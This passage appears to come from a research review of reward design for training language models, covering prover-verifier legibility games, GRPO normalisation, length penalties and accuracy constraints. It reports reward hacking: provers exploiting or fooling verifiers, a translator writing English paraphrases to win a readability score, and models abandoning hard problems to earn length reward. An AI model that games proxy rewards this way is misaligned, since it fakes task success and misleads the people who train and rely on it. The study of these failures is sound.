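$$R=\begin{cases}+V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the answer is correct}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the answer is wrong}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The reward penalizes a wrong answer more the more convincing it is, so it is not a plain sum. But convincingness can still make up for a mistake. A wrong solution with slightly above-average convincingness, $V'=0.2$, receives −0.2, while a correct one with slightly below-average convincingness receives −1. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put convincingness first because this helped training converge.

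The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and people could check its solutions as well as they could check the original model's. Its accuracy was still lower than that of the model trained only for correctness, at about 60% compared with 80%, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The prover still solved most of the problems, so this is evidence of lower accuracy, not of an abandoned task.

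They also tried a reward that gives the verifier's score only for correct answers. The sneaky prover did not consistently need longer to fool the verifier in later rounds, so they dropped this version without testing it on people. A third version, the counterpart of a car that maximises only legibility, rewarded convincingness alone, whether or not the answer was right. In several rounds the prover learned to exploit the verifier, and its own accuracy fell below 20%.

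### Separating the solver from the writer

Part of the loss in accuracy may come from requiring the prover to work out the answer in the same text that the verifier reads. Kirchner and colleagues, whose prover was trained this way, suggested training a second model to turn the working into a readable proof.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system. They trained a solver for correctness alone and then froze it. A separate "translator" rewrites each solution for a small verifier and receives a fixed penalty if it changes the final answer. Training for readability can then change how the solution is written, but it has little influence on the final answer.

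The solver was right on 57.0% of the test problems, and the solver and translator together on 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A prover trained in the ordinary game was right on only 22.3%.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of separation. As Kim and Lee acknowledge, their ordinary prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its poor result. They didn't test readability on people, and report only that the solutions became shorter and more structured.

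Some models already partly separate their reasoning from the answer they present. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, three models trained on outcomes, often mix nonsensical phrases into their reasoning and then give a coherent final response. That response may be enough for a reader to check the answer, but it is less useful for understanding how the model reached it.

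### A translation with no Japanese in it

The clearest case of an abandoned task comes from translation. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was the sum of a translation-quality score and a readability score. One model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese.

In their example, the model paraphrases an English sentence in English instead of translating it into Japanese. The paraphrase scores 0.57 for quality and 0.99 for readability, a total of 1.56. A Japanese translation by a model trained with their remedy scores 0.69 and 0.40, a total of 1.09. The paraphrase has the higher total because it loses only 0.12 points of quality and gains 0.59 points of readability. Both scores were also flawed, since the Japanese readability score was nearly perfect for a text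 with no Japanese in it, and the quality score was only a little lower even though the model hadn't translated the sentence.

The training method added to the problem. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most of the studies below also use, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely. Ichihara and colleagues show that when the summed rewards are uncorrelated, the reward that varies most within the group influences $A_i$ most. They therefore normalise each reward separately before adding them. With this change, the model wrote Japanese. An AI judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the model trained with GRPO.

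Separate normalisation balances the rewards, but it doesn't prioritise the task. If a group contains two responses from the worked example, one correct but unreadable and the other readable but wrong, their raw rewards sum to 1 and 0.5, so GRPO favours the correct one. After separate normalisation, each response gets +1 for one reward and −1 for the other, so they tie.

### Format and length

Other added rewards have had very different effects on accuracy. In *DeepSeek-R1 (2025)*, a reward for keeping to one language made the model's reasoning easier to read, while results in maths stayed about the same and coding got slightly worse. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language (2026)* cites a small model for which a similar reward did not lower accuracy. In *CLARity (2025)*, a reward for matching fixed text patterns lowered answer accuracy by 11.4%, as the model wrote shorter responses that fitted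 the patterns. *Reasoning Under 1 Billion (2025)* describes a model with half a billion parameters that shortened its responses and optimised for a simple reward for integer answers, but got few answers right.

Many recent studies reward short responses. A short solution is not necessarily readable, but brevity, like readability, is a second term in the sum that the model can often improve more easily than correctness.

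*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) gave models 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A correct response over the limit therefore earned the same as a wrong one within it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. In a larger model, lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. The model clearly started to use more tokens only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

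*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss. The researchers gave a small model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted up to 0.3 points for length. After 400 training steps, the model used 41% fewer tokens and solved 86.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test, down from 88.8% before training. After 1,200 steps, it used 90% fewer tokens and solved 68.0%. On 30 problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, its accuracy fell from 30% to zero.

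On the AIME problems, giving up was close to optimal, because a full-length attempt loses 0.3 points for length and only breaks even with a 30% chance of success. On MATH-500, however, the later model did worse on the objective it was trained on. The total from accuracy and average length fell from about 0.75 at step 400 to about 0.66 at step 1,200. This suggests that giving up there was a failure of training rather than the best policy under the combined objective.

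GRPO offers a partial explanation. If every response in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only by the length penalty. With a penalty of $\beta$ per token and lengths $\ell_i$,

$$A_i=\frac{-\beta\,\ell_i+\beta\,\text{mean}(\ell)}{\beta\,\text{std}(\ell)}=-\frac{\ell_i-\text{mean}(\ell)}{\text{std}(\ell)}$$

The weight $\beta$ cancels in these groups, so a tiny penalty favours short responses as strongly as a large one. A small weight therefore gives no protection here, although it often protects an agent that computes its best policy. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps $A_i$ at ±1 in a group of two and below 4 in a group of 16, so Lee and colleagues can't be right when they also argue that it can grow without limit as the lengths become more alike.

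### Paying only for correct answers

A conditional reward removes this pressure because every wrong response gets the same reward, regardless of length. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested one that gives the length point only if the answer is also correct. The table shows their results on AIME for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
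| Plain sum, GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Plain sum, separate normalisation | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Conditional reward, GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Conditional reward, separate normalisation | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The conditional reward raised accuracy with both methods, but more responses ran over the limit. A designer who puts correctness first should expect this trade-off. Under the plain sum, the same model lost accuracy only on AIME and improved on all four of the other maths tests. There was no sign that it had stopped attempting answers.

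*Your Models Have Thought Enough (2025)* also found that accuracy was higher and responses were shorter when only correct answers could earn the reward for brevity. When wrong answers could earn it too, a short wrong answer and a long correct one received similar total rewards, which weakened the incentive to shorten correct answers.

Training can still go wrong under a conditional reward. Lee and colleagues ran training twice with such a reward, which gave a bonus of up to 0.3 for short correct answers. One run ended at 84.4% on MATH-500 and the other at 59.6%. By the bound derived earlier, the best policy under this reward should keep at least $1/1.3$ of the attainable accuracy, or about 68%, so the second run ended well short of the best policy. Even the better run fell from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a harder test.

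A model also learns less from hard problems if every failure earns zero reward. *DLER (2025)* cut off responses that exceeded a length limit. Early in training, about half of the problems had no rewarded response in 16 attempts, which biased the model towards easier problems that it could already solve within the limit.

### A minimum accuracy

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought*, object that a weighted reward makes correctness a "tunable preference". They instead minimise response length while requiring accuracy to stay close to that of a frozen copy of the original model. If the new model's accuracy on a batch of problems falls too far below the copy's, the next training step improves only accuracy. Otherwise, it only shortens the responses. A second stage then improves accuracy while holding length near the level already reached.

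For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on two tests rose from 84.8% to 85.4%, with 27% fewer tokens. For a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy across the tests fell from 65.8% to 63.0%, with 45% fewer tokens. A minimum that the algorithm enforces on training batches may not hold on new problems, and it applies only to the average. Among the grade-school problems where the smaller model's responses became shorter, accuracy fell on 20.0% and rose on 24.4%.

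An adaptive multiplier is another way to enforce a minimum. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, minimise a token budget $L$ subject to a success rate $R$ of at least $C$. They start from the objective

$$L+\mu\,(C-R)$$

and update the multiplier after each step, never letting it fall below zero:

$$\mu\leftarrow\mu+\eta\,(C-R)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the update. If the model succeeds too rarely, $\mu$ rises and correct answers count for more. If it succeeds often enough, $\mu$ falls and training concentrates on length.

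The multiplier needs careful tuning in practice, so Gao and colleagues replaced it with an accuracy threshold. If the model had got at least 80% of its previous attempts at a question right, they reduced the token budget for that question. Otherwise, they restored the full budget of about 16,000 tokens. Average accuracy on five tests rose from 48.6% to 56.2%, and responses became 65% shorter. Some of the improvement probably came from further training on correct answers. Rival methods with a length penalty in the reward scored between 35.0% and 53.4%.

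Lee and colleagues keep the conditional reward but adjust the size of its bonus. They raise the weight on brevity by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and cut it by 5% when accuracy drops by at least two percentage points over 100 steps. The model finished at 88.4% on MATH-500 with 62% fewer tokens, although accuracy on the test's hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Because the rule responds only to recent drops, accuracy could fall by just under two points every 100 steps without triggering a cut, which would add up to nearly 24 points over 1,200 steps. Wu and colleagues' comparison with the original model would catch such a decline.

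A constraint protects only the quantity it applies to. *LACONIC (2026)* and *Leash (2025)* also use multipliers, but they maximise task reward subject to a limit on average length. If that limit is too low for the problems, the multiplier rises until the responses are short enough, and the constraint does not stop accuracy from falling.
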